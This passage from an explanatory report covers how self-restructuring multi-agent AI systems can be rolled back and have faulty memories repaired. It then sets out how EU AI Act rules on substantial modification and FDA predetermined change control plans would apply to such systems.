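An undo procedure has to work from different starting points. If a change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the instruction "set it back to 30" is wrong for another system where the limit had been 45. So the system must record the old value before making the change. When Sah and colleagues gave the model a wider range of undo operations and up to four attempts, it produced working procedures for 180 of the 197 failures.

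Saving a copy of the affected parts worked better than the undo procedures. When later changes had affected other parts of the system, saved copies reversed the original change in all 300 tests, and the undo procedures did so in 243. When later changes had affected the same parts, the numbers fell to 159 and 131. Undoing a change is therefore much harder once the system has built on it. These experiments used a model of the harness that excluded outside services.

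Owners who restore an earlier topology also have to decide what to do with memories formed since the change. Restoring the old memories too would lose useful lessons, but the new ones may not suit the restored system. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that needed a cloth but had picked up a hand towel. A rollback correctly returned it to the point before it took the towel, but a note it had kept discouraged it from choosing the right cloth, and it repeated the mistake.

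*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a more selective repair. Software maps which memories influenced which later steps, traces everything that may depend on a faulty memory, and keeps conclusions that have independent support. It then repeats only the affected steps that matter for the answer. It can also quarantine a memory, so that auditors can still see it but the agents can't. The method could help repair the later effects of a bad link, but someone must first identify the faulty memories, and some actions outside the system can't be undone.

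### Rules for systems that change

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. The conference system would probably not count as one, but a group of agents that ranks job applicants would. A provider must show through a conformity assessment that such a system meets the requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains what happens when the system later changes.

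Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, that company can take on the provider's role and duties.

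Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, covered it in the original assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

A provider of a self-restructuring system could try to use this exception by defining a range of permitted changes. The documentation might list the agents and tools the system can use, the links it may add or remove, the tests each change must pass, and the checks and human approvals the system may never remove. Reconnecting approved agents within those limits could reasonably count as a planned change, but adding a new agent with access to a new tool probably would not. CERRE suggests that guidance should list added tools, agent scaffolding and altered human oversight among the changes that may affect compliance.

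The exception in Article 43(4) covers changes the provider has determined in advance, and a rule for generating thousands of topologies may not be specific enough to qualify. The exception also applies to systems that "continue to learn", and it is unclear whether this includes a system that rearranges its agents without training a model.

Even a planned change can cause problems elsewhere. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with connected AI systems. One estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its result to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarm thresholds after the operation. An update declared in advance makes the first system more accurate, but the other two now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. Perhaps none of the systems has undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk of the whole arrangement has changed. The same could happen in a hierarchy whose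 owners approve each agent separately.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It didn't change Articles 3(23) or 43(4). *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission was still preparing them in June 2026, according to CERRE.

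The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical software. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market a device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

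A medical system that reorganises itself could fit such a plan if its possible changes were few and specific. For example, the plan might allow it to switch between three tested arrangements of the same agents when one performs better on a protected set of cases. An open-ended search that invents new agents would be much harder to include, because the manufacturer couldn't describe each change or its risks in advance.
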